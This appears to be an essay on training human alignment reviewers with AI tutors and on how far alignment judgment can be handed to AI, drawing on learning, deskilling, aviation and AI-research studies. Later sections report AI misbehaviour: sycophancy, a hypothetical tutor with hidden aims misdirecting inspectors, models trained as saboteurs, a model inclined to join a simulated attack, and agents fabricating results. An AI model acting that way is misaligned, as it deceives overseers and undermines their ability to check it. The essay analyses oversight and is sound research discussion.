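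Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied the surviving patterns in three stages. They attempted a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles built on the same patterns. Nobody named or explained the patterns to them. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. They did better on 8 of the 13 patterns, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

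Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had no comparison group, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The grandmaster who started with no correct answers gained the most, but some of that gain may be regression to the mean. Still, top experts seem able to learn a new idea from about four worked examples, even when nobody can put it into words, which is encouraging for a subject that depends on tacit knowledge.

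### Why the players could trust their teacher

The grandmasters' test counted AlphaZero's answers as correct, and the Go researchers also used a program to grade the players. This is reasonable because wins and losses show how strong a program is in either game. No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Professionals therefore have good reason to trust such a program's evaluation of a bad move.

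Shin, Kim and Kim point out that a program that plays no better than people could not judge people's moves "with any authority." An AI tutor in alignment would probably be in that position on the hardest questions. It might be a better judge than its trainees, but nobody could show this by having it win games. Trainees would have to decide how far to trust its view of whether AI systems are safe, and making that decision is part of what they came to learn.

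### A drill with the answers on record

The tutor doesn't need this authority where a finished project supplies the answer. Drills based on such projects could follow the grandmasters' lesson, in which the learner answers first, then sees the solution, then tries new cases that depend on the same idea.

An AI tutor could use a forecasting exercise to teach that training on cases like the test can improve the score without fixing the model. The tutor could describe Anthropic's experiment with the blackmail dilemmas, report that misbehaviour on the test almost disappeared, and ask the trainee to estimate, with reasons, the chance that the model also did better on separate audits. If the trainee answers 80 per cent, say, the tutor asks how closely the audits resemble the training cases, lets the trainee revise the forecast, and then reveals that the model did no better on the audits. The next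 few cases look different but test the same idea. They must include some where the improvement did carry over, or the trainee could do well by always predicting that it didn't.

The tutor can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for something that did not happen scores 0.64, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. After fifty cases, a total below 12.5 would show that the trainee had done better than by answering 0.5 every time, and the tutor could sort the worst forecasts by the mistake behind them.

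Go players seem to have learned most when they could ask what would have followed from a different move. An AI tutor could answer some questions of this kind by running the experiment, since training a small model can take half an hour. It could also have models made with planted flaws of the kind the trainee tends to miss. The supply of such cases has no obvious limit, whereas the number of finished projects grows only as fast as the field's research.

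The tutor can run this drill without being a good judge of research, because the answers come from the record. This matters because the best model in the *TASTE* study matched researchers' confident preferences only 60 per cent of the time. If the trainee asked a question the record doesn't answer, such as whether ten clean results justify releasing a system, the tutor could list the assumptions the results share and argue the opposite case. That might help the trainee reason better, but the tutor could offer only an opinion on whether the final verdict was right. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* wrote their own answer keys, which worked because anyone competent can check the answers to GRE questions, but an alignment tutor that wrote its own key to the release question would be teaching its opinion as fact.

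If most trainees learned from the same tutor, they would also pick up the same blind spots. Cerioli and colleagues cite research that links AI in board games to more novel play but also to convergence on fewer patterns. Convergence does little harm in Go as long as the shared moves win, but alignment reviewers who had converged might all approve the same unsound paper.

### How much time a tutor could save

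How much a tutor shortens training depends on how much of the training covers questions with checkable answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training an alignment expert takes 48 months, 60 per cent of that time goes on checkable questions, and a tutor makes that part ten times faster.

- The checkable part takes 0.6 × 48 = 28.8 months without the tutor and 2.9 months with it.
- The rest takes 0.4 × 48 = 19.2 months either way.
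- The total is now about 22 months, so training is 2.2 times faster.

If a share *c* of the training is checkable and the tutor speeds up that part by a factor *s*, the whole training takes 48 × (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*) months. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table shows the total time for different checkable shares.

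| Checkable share | Total if that part is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43 months | 39 months | 38 months |
| 40% | 38 months | 31 months | 29 months |
| 60% | 34 months | 22 months | 19 months |
| 80% | 29 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 26 months | 9 months | 5 months |

With a tenfold speed-up, raising the checkable share from 60 to 80 per cent saves almost nine months. Keeping the share at 60 per cent and making the tutor infinitely fast saves less than three months. Beyond a certain point, a better tutor therefore helps less than making more questions checkable, for example by planting more realistic flaws.

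A tenfold speed-up is also a generous assumption. The Harvard students gained about twice as much from their tutor as from a class, the Navy's tutor took half as long as its courses, and *StudentBench* found no advantage over a human tutor. Only the comparison with sailors' years in the fleet suggests a larger speed-up. People can also absorb only a limited amount in a day. When the human tutors in the LearnLM trial edited the model's messages, their most common reason was to change the pace, often because a pupil had lost patience with its questions. A twofold speed-up on 60 per cent of the 48 months would cut the total to about 34.

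Even 34 months would be much shorter than the 5 to 10 years it takes to train a weapons designer, but most of that difference comes from the invented starting figure of 48 months. The same twofold speed-up would cut a weapons designer's 10 years to 7.

The calculation also assumes that trainees learn what they are supposed to learn during the 19 months without checkable answers. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give reason to doubt this, because practice without clear feedback can increase confidence without improving judgment. In that case, a trainee who finished in 22 months would be no better at the uncheckable part than one who took 48, and could sign safety assessments two years sooner.

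## Would experts trained by AI be able to judge without it?

Trainees could come to depend on AI in two ways. If the AI does too much of the work, they may never develop the skill, or may slowly lose it. They may also learn a great deal from the AI but copy its judgment, including its mistakes. Taking the AI away exposes a missing skill at once, because trainees' results get worse, but it doesn't expose copied judgment, because they keep making the same mistakes.

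### When the AI does the exercise

The tutoring trials mostly used systems set up to teach, but an ordinary chatbot will do the exercise if asked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in high-school maths classes with nearly a thousand pupils. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Ordinary GPT-4 improved performance during practice by 48 per cent, but when the pupils who had used it took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this loss. A summary of the experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch".

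Adults who can use AI however they like divide in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

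The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need when they check code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this skill by making mistakes. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one in the AI group.

They also watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant, three of which went with good quiz scores:

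- Seven people asked only conceptual questions and solved the tasks themselves. They averaged 65 per cent.
- Three asked for explanations along with the code and averaged 68 per cent.
- Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86 per cent.

Another twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their three groups averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. Weighted by group size, their average was about 33 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent for the twelve who used the assistant to understand the work, who scored close to the people with no AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect keener programmers asking better questions.

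The same pattern appears in a much larger sample. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 participants in total. People worked through fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which they lost without warning for the last three questions. On those last three reading questions, the AI group got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the control group got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

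In the first fractions trial, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had not, but the way the trial excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second trial, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. Most of the harm was among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent.

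These participants had nothing to gain from a right answer, and they took the test right after a session of about 15 minutes. The harm might have worn off by the next day. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using records from an online maths platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, though the 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 44 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

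Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from these trends rather than observing it directly. But the contrast between the two kinds of test is hard to explain any other way. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that students were learning more.

Not every study finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment on a changing decision task in which AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

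Little of this evidence concerns experts doing the work they are expert in. Over half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, but they were novices with Trio. Liu and colleagues' participants already knew the basics of fractions and reading, but were doing school exercises. In both studies, participants could use the AI for at most 35 minutes. So the findings are more relevant to how a newcomer to alignment would learn than to what would happen to a researcher who already has good judgment.

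Newcomers will spend most of their working day with AI agents that design and run experiments for them, so a tutor that withholds answers solves only part of the problem. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they studied did, because users don't even have to work out what to ask.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Experts have more skill to lose, and the best-known evidence that they lose it comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot growths, and the doctors used it in some examinations but not in others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it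 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

This study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal.

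A later trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7 per cent while they had it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Their odds of finding one after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

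Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the system, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

The seven less experienced Norwegians did benefit from the AI while they had it, with their rate rising from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent, but it fell to 36.3 per cent without the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement over the starting point. Some of these doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small improvement. Still, they seem to have learned little from months of using a tool that pointed out polyps.

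Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, said in Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now."

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the aids off.

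The thinking skills needed for flying had declined more. When the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, only one got from arrival to an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Casner and colleagues also made an altimeter lag behind the true height and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such a fault. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A reviewer of AI-written research could likewise notice that a result looks odd and then carry on as if it were sound.

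The weapons record doesn't show whether reviewing work maintains a skill as well as doing it does. Airline pilots are a good test, because airlines expect them to follow the computer's progress on a chart and check its calculations. In a study of 16 pilots, those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, and this accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation between them. So reviewing may maintain judgment, but only in people who keep working the problem out for themselves. This evidence is a correlation, and nobody had tested the pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

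Even hand-flying skill may fade more than these pilots suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach with little automation. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. If alignment judgment also depends on recent practice, a long career won't preserve it in researchers who have stopped working through the evidence themselves.

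*ICAO Study* (Massy-Beresford and Broderick) reports that a working group of the UN's aviation agency found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, advises airlines to balance automation with maintaining manual skills. Yet in a survey of 23 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, 30 per cent admitted knowing little about how well their own pilots could fly by hand. Airlines can test this in a simulator within hours, but an AI company has no comparable way to learn whether its safety reviewers' judgment is getting worse.

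### Copying a verdict and checking it

A trainee can also practise every day and learn only to agree with the tutor. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes copying a verdict from checking it. In one example, the claim is that a sports drink improves performance in adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient, and a learner who trusts the assistant can give the same answer without reading about the trial.

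Trattner's remedy is to ask which change to the trial would alter the verdict. The right answer is to run it in adults who don't exercise regularly, and a learner can't infer that from the verdict alone. An alignment tutor could likewise ask which discovery would overturn a safety study's conclusion, instead of asking whether the study shows that a model is honest. One such discovery would be evidence that the model had detected the test.

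The theory predicts that people check less as they come to trust an assistant more. An assistant that is always right could therefore teach less than one that sometimes errs. Trattner gives a formula for how trust changes. Suppose someone tells a learner that the assistant is right a share *r* of the time, and the learner gives this statement as much weight as *k* observed verdicts. After the learner has seen *n* verdicts, of which *m* were right, the learner's estimate of the assistant's reliability is

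(*k* × *r* + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

Suppose a company warns trainees that its AI tutor is right only 80 per cent of the time, and they give the warning as much weight as seeing the tutor get 8 out of 10 answers right. The tutor then gets 40 out of 40 right in drills based on finished research. The trainees' estimate of its accuracy rises to (8 + 40) / 50, or 96 per cent, and the warning now has little effect. But all 40 questions had known answers, so the drills are poor evidence of the tutor's accuracy on questions that nobody can check. Trainees who trusted it just as much on those questions would stop scrutinising its answers when scrutiny is most needed.

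Misplaced trust in AI can make people's judgments worse. In one experiment that Trattner cites, correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate, while incorrect advice made them about 15 points less accurate. In other experiments, people who judged the nutrients in meals learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than from being told whether they were right. This suggests that a tutor should often explain the considerations without giving its verdict.

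Trattner has so far tested the theory only in simulations. The theory also assumes that a correct explanation from an independent source follows every answer. Finished projects can supply one, but on questions that alignment researchers can't yet settle, the explanation would have to come from the tutor.

### When the tutor is the system to be judged

Alignment trainees may later have to assess the safety of their own AI tutor, or of a successor that shares much of its training. Suppose the tutor puts too much weight on clean test results, and a generation of reviewers learns to do the same. Their company then asks them whether its next model is safe, and AI agents with the same weakness write a report that relies heavily on clean tests. The reviewers sincerely find it convincing. They may be good at most of their work, but they can't see this flaw because they learned it as good practice.

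The weapons programmes had a milder version of this problem. Old records could be wrong, and designers worried that their successors would trust the simulation codes too much. But nobody had trained the records or the codes to win a reader's approval. Fogbank's makers left the vital impurity out of their records simply because they didn't know about it.

Developers train language models on human approval, which favours errors that people find plausible. Liu and colleagues link such short-term rewards to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic tutor might praise a trainee's weak argument for releasing a model, and the trainee would remember it as a good one. A tutor with hidden aims could deliberately teach its future inspectors to look for problems in the wrong places.

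Human mentors also pass on their errors, such as the idea that a TEA laser's electrodes needed very exact machining. Lasers with rough electrodes worked, which exposed that mistake, but alignment researchers have no such demonstration for many of their questions. They do have mentors who disagree, so one mentor's students can challenge what another's have learned. That would happen less if most of the field shared one AI tutor. Human mentors can be vain or stubborn, but researchers trained by an AI may also have to certify that their tutor is safe to deploy.

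Trainees could learn from several AI tutors made by different developers. This should expose faults that only one developer has introduced, including a hidden aim in one model. Trainees might also think harder when the tutors disagree, because they can't copy both verdicts. However, the tutors may agree because they share an error. Developers draw on much of the same public writing about alignment, and they all use human approval in training. In that case, the tutors' agreement would be weak evidence, like the agreement among the ten papers that relied on one assumption.

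### What a test without the tutor should measure

The other obvious safeguard is to test trainees without AI. Trattner sets out what this requires for people who check factual claims, and most of it applies to alignment. The test should come after a delay, to measure what people have retained, and should use new cases, so that nobody can pass by remembering old ones. It also needs two comparison groups, one that spent the same time practising without AI and one that did no extra practice.

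Trattner proposes two measures. Suppose that, straight after training, reviewers who learned from an AI tutor judge 85 per cent of studies correctly with AI and 65 per cent without it. One measure, the tool-removal cost, is the difference of 20 points. It doesn't show that anybody has lost skill, because the AI may simply be a useful tool.

The second measure, the epistemic transfer effect, compares the groups months later, when neither has AI. If reviewers who used the tutor and reviewers who practised without it both score 60 per cent, the effect is zero, and the tutor has done no harm compared with ordinary practice. If the second group scores 70, the effect is −10 points, and the tutor has left its trainees worse off than ordinary practice would have. Both Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues, tested people within minutes, so their results can't show what the effect would be months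 later.

Examiners would also have to watch candidates to make sure they didn't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25 to 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check for AI use with screen recordings.

Even a well-supervised test can miss copied judgment. Suppose 100 studies each have a serious flaw, and a tutor can find 90 of the flaws. A trainee who has copied the tutor's judgment perfectly finds the same 90 without help and outscores a second trainee, who learned elsewhere and finds only 70. But if the second trainee's mistakes are unrelated to the tutor's, that trainee finds 7 of the 10 flaws that the tutor misses. A company that already uses the tutor's model to check research would still find 90 flaws after adding the first trainee, but would find 97 after adding the second.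 If the 10 flaws that the tutor misses are hard for everyone, the second trainee might find only two or three of them, which is still more than the first trainee would add.

Performing well without the AI is therefore not enough to show that a person can check its work. The exam must include cases that the AI tutor gets wrong, with answers from a source other than the tutor. Models with planted flaws could supply some of these cases, since the AI agent in *AuditBench* failed to identify the flaw in 42 per cent of its investigations even with its most useful tool. An examiner could test trainees on the models that their own tutor had failed on, and compare their results with those of people who had never used it. If the trainees did much worse than the other group on these models but just as well on the rest, they would probably have picked up the tutor's blind spots.

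An exam like this can only include mistakes that somebody has already found. If the tutor, the examiners and the people who planted the flaws all share a false belief about what makes an AI system safe, the answer key will contain that belief, and the trainees who learned it best will get the highest marks.

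## Does the judgment have to be held by people?

When the United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, it had to train people again, because only people could hold the skill. An AI model with alignment judgment would store that judgment in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Anyone with the file could copy the weights exactly, run thousands of copies of the model at once, or load the same model ten years later. This works even for skills that nobody can put into words, such as AlphaZero's ability to recognize a good plan. A model could therefore preserve tacit knowledge as reliably as an archive preserves a blueprint, and the knowledge would not be lost through retirement.

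Some researchers want AI to hold this judgment. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes to build a model as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* If that worked, people could let much of their expertise lapse with little harm.

A stored model's judgment would go out of date as newer systems behaved differently, and its successors might not inherit it. Copies of the model would also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be little more reliable than one copy's opinion. Developers could retrain an outdated model and use several different ones, but it is harder to establish whether any AI has the judgment to begin with.

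### Ten failures and 28 researchers

AI systems that do research already perform well on alignment problems that come with a score. Chen and colleagues compared their systems with 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten model failures in the study. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for training a model out of a failure. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The team carried out each idea and measured how much it closed the gap between the original model's benchmark scores and perfect scores.

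On all seven failures, the best AI method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead and cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the AI either. In 30 further runs, the AI researchers had to try one person's idea faithfully before improving or abandoning it. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

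The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted ideas without seeing how they scored, while the AI researchers could test and revise their methods for up to 48 hours. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the top score among many is usually partly luck. Suppose all the methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 150 would then score about 5 points too high, and the best of four (roughly the number of human ideas per failure) about 2 points too high, so luck alone would give the AI a lead of about 3 points. Luck can't explain all of the AI's results, though, because for all ten failures the top AI methods also beat the original models on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen.

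The AI researchers didn't need anyone to give them ideas, but they relied heavily on ideas that others had already published. Every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although this was a single trial. 98 per cent of the AI's methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper.

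People also decided what counted as success. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, picked three to five benchmarks for each and kept another one hidden. When the AI researchers tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The value of their work therefore depended on someone choosing a varied set of benchmarks.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is closer to research judgment. The model or human expert being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it. Every attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one powerful processor. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt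 became the standard for that task.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency with a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of processing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

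The experts remained better at telling real results from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A reviewer that did the same might mistake a lucky run for evidence that a model had become safer.

The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score, which alignment researchers often lack. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and told the models only that their work would be scored, not how. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Still, both models seem to have lost about half their efficiency when they had to work out for themselves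 what counted as success.

*TasteVal* doesn't measure skill at choosing which problems are worth solving. In making that choice, even the best model in the *TASTE* study often disagreed with researchers' confident preferences.

### Three ways to evaluate research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research according to how people can evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measurement has improved. The tasks in both studies above are of this kind.
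- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative and which explanation fits the data best. These questions are fuzzier, but further experiments can expose a bad answer. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because people have reliable ways to check proofs.
- In conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue over it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are examples.

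A great conceptual breakthrough can still count as normal science. Einstein's theory of relativity does, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Alignment includes all three kinds. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is number-go-up research. Studying why a model trained to write insecure code starts misbehaving in other ways is normal science. Working out which dangers to prepare for is largely conceptual, and Carlsmith thinks putting together a safety assessment is partly conceptual too.

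He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, since people have a good record of evaluating them. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using a great deal of it to find better ways to check the rest. For example, researchers could test supervision methods on string theory by seeing whether physicists from other specialties could reach recent results with help from an AI that had never seen those results.

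### Two papers that the experts rejected

This plan requires AI to be good at normal science, and the evidence for that is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and rented processors for its experiments.

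The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and given up on them within hours. They never started again with a new approach, although each had more than half its budget for AI models left.

In the second project, the agent tried a few warning signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Someone who ran a few tests for deception, found nothing and declared a model honest would make the same mistake.

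Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. Their results are also already somewhat dated. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed most of the same faults. But in *TasteVal* the multiplier rose from 0.84 for Opus 4.8 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better on open-ended questions as well.

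There are signs that AI agents can hold this judgment. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system in which several agents, running on different models, choose their own directions. The agents worked on questions about neural networks with no score to guide them, and they rediscovered known findings and made some new ones. However, the paper reports a substantial gap between the agents and human researchers.

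### The client who can't judge the expert

Even if AI becomes excellent at alignment research, people still have to recognise good work when they receive it. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, compares them to a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The client may ask for something impossible or misunderstand the answer, and may also hire a confident fraud, because it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. A client who doesn't notice that the work has failed can't fix it by trying again.

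In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and the model gives a reassuring answer. An engineer examines the model's internal activity and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The engineer's boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. Neither of them realises that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

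Wentworth concludes that people who hope to hand alignment to AI should learn more about alignment themselves. This helps even if they don't become full experts, because someone who knows a little more will usually catch a few more mistakes. But they should study the problems specific to systems much smarter than people, since methods that work on today's models may not work on such systems.

A later reviewer of the essay replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, because otherwise a person who solved alignment would have no better chance of convincing others than a person with a wrong solution. The reviewer added that developers could train an AI to explain its work as helpfully as possible, but conceded that people who know little about alignment couldn't test whether this training still worked when the subject was alignment. The reviewer thought outsourcing might be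 somewhat useful to a very cautious developer that took one step at a time, but not to a reckless one.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives this reply some support. The AI reviewers that the agents used to check their drafts raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that a few failed signals don't show that every signal would fail. The agents could therefore find faults that they couldn't repair. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers could tell good research from bad or would simply have rejected every paper.

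Checking is also easier when the fault is visible in the finished work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. It cites a study that found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80 per cent of its coding-agent tasks. To catch this, a reviewer has to look at the code and logs as well as the paper.

Who did the work also matters. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes an alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't have invented such a detailed and consistent story. A superintelligent suspect could have, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get the research right. They know less about what an AI was trying to do, and its training may have left mainly the errors that reviewers overlook.

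People may therefore be able to check research that they couldn't have produced, which makes Wentworth's requirement less demanding. They would still need to know what a serious fault looks like and where to search for one.

### Deciding what to measure

AI research agents are good at improving a measure once they have one, so the choice of measure becomes more important. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could design a good benchmark for other research agents. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which is too easy to reveal much. The agent then built tests of whether AI can tell when a paper's authors have properly answered a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence instruction and 65.9 on the version built from detailed instructions and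 sources chosen by a person. The benchmarks the agent built unaided also failed validity checks more often.

These benchmarks had only ten tasks each, and the agent built one without direction in only one run. On another topic, detailed instructions lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Li and colleagues expect people's advantage to change as models improve, and *TasteVal* offers a hint of this. Models that had no score to work with made their own tests, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. The newer Opus 5.0 often took the more sensible approach of looking for public data similar to what it expected to be scored on.

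People will still have to make part of the choice, however capable the models become. An AI can't decide for its developers how much usefulness they would give up for more honesty, because that depends on what they want. The developers need expertise to judge whether a benchmark measures what they want or only something that resembles it.

### Deciding whether to trust the AI judge

Somebody also has to weigh results that conflict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an unfinished version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not flag that version as severely misaligned. Averaging all the results could have hidden the problem, and recognizing that one alarming result can matter more than many reassuring ones takes judgment.

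An AI could do this weighing if people had good grounds to trust it, but there is no agreed standard for judging that. The alignment researchers whom Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own, and no consensus on what would be good enough.

Trials with known answers can supply some of the grounds. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse the other two. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the trial provides little evidence about models that would.

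Outside checks also help. When Anthropic searched for cases of Claude breaking into real computer systems during security tests, it relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts from a huge collection. The agents selected about 141,000 but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found that set only while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

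A company could also have people re-examine a random sample of what its AI judge approves. Suppose it wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 approved studies has a serious flaw. The number of studies that people must examine without finding one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01 × *d*)

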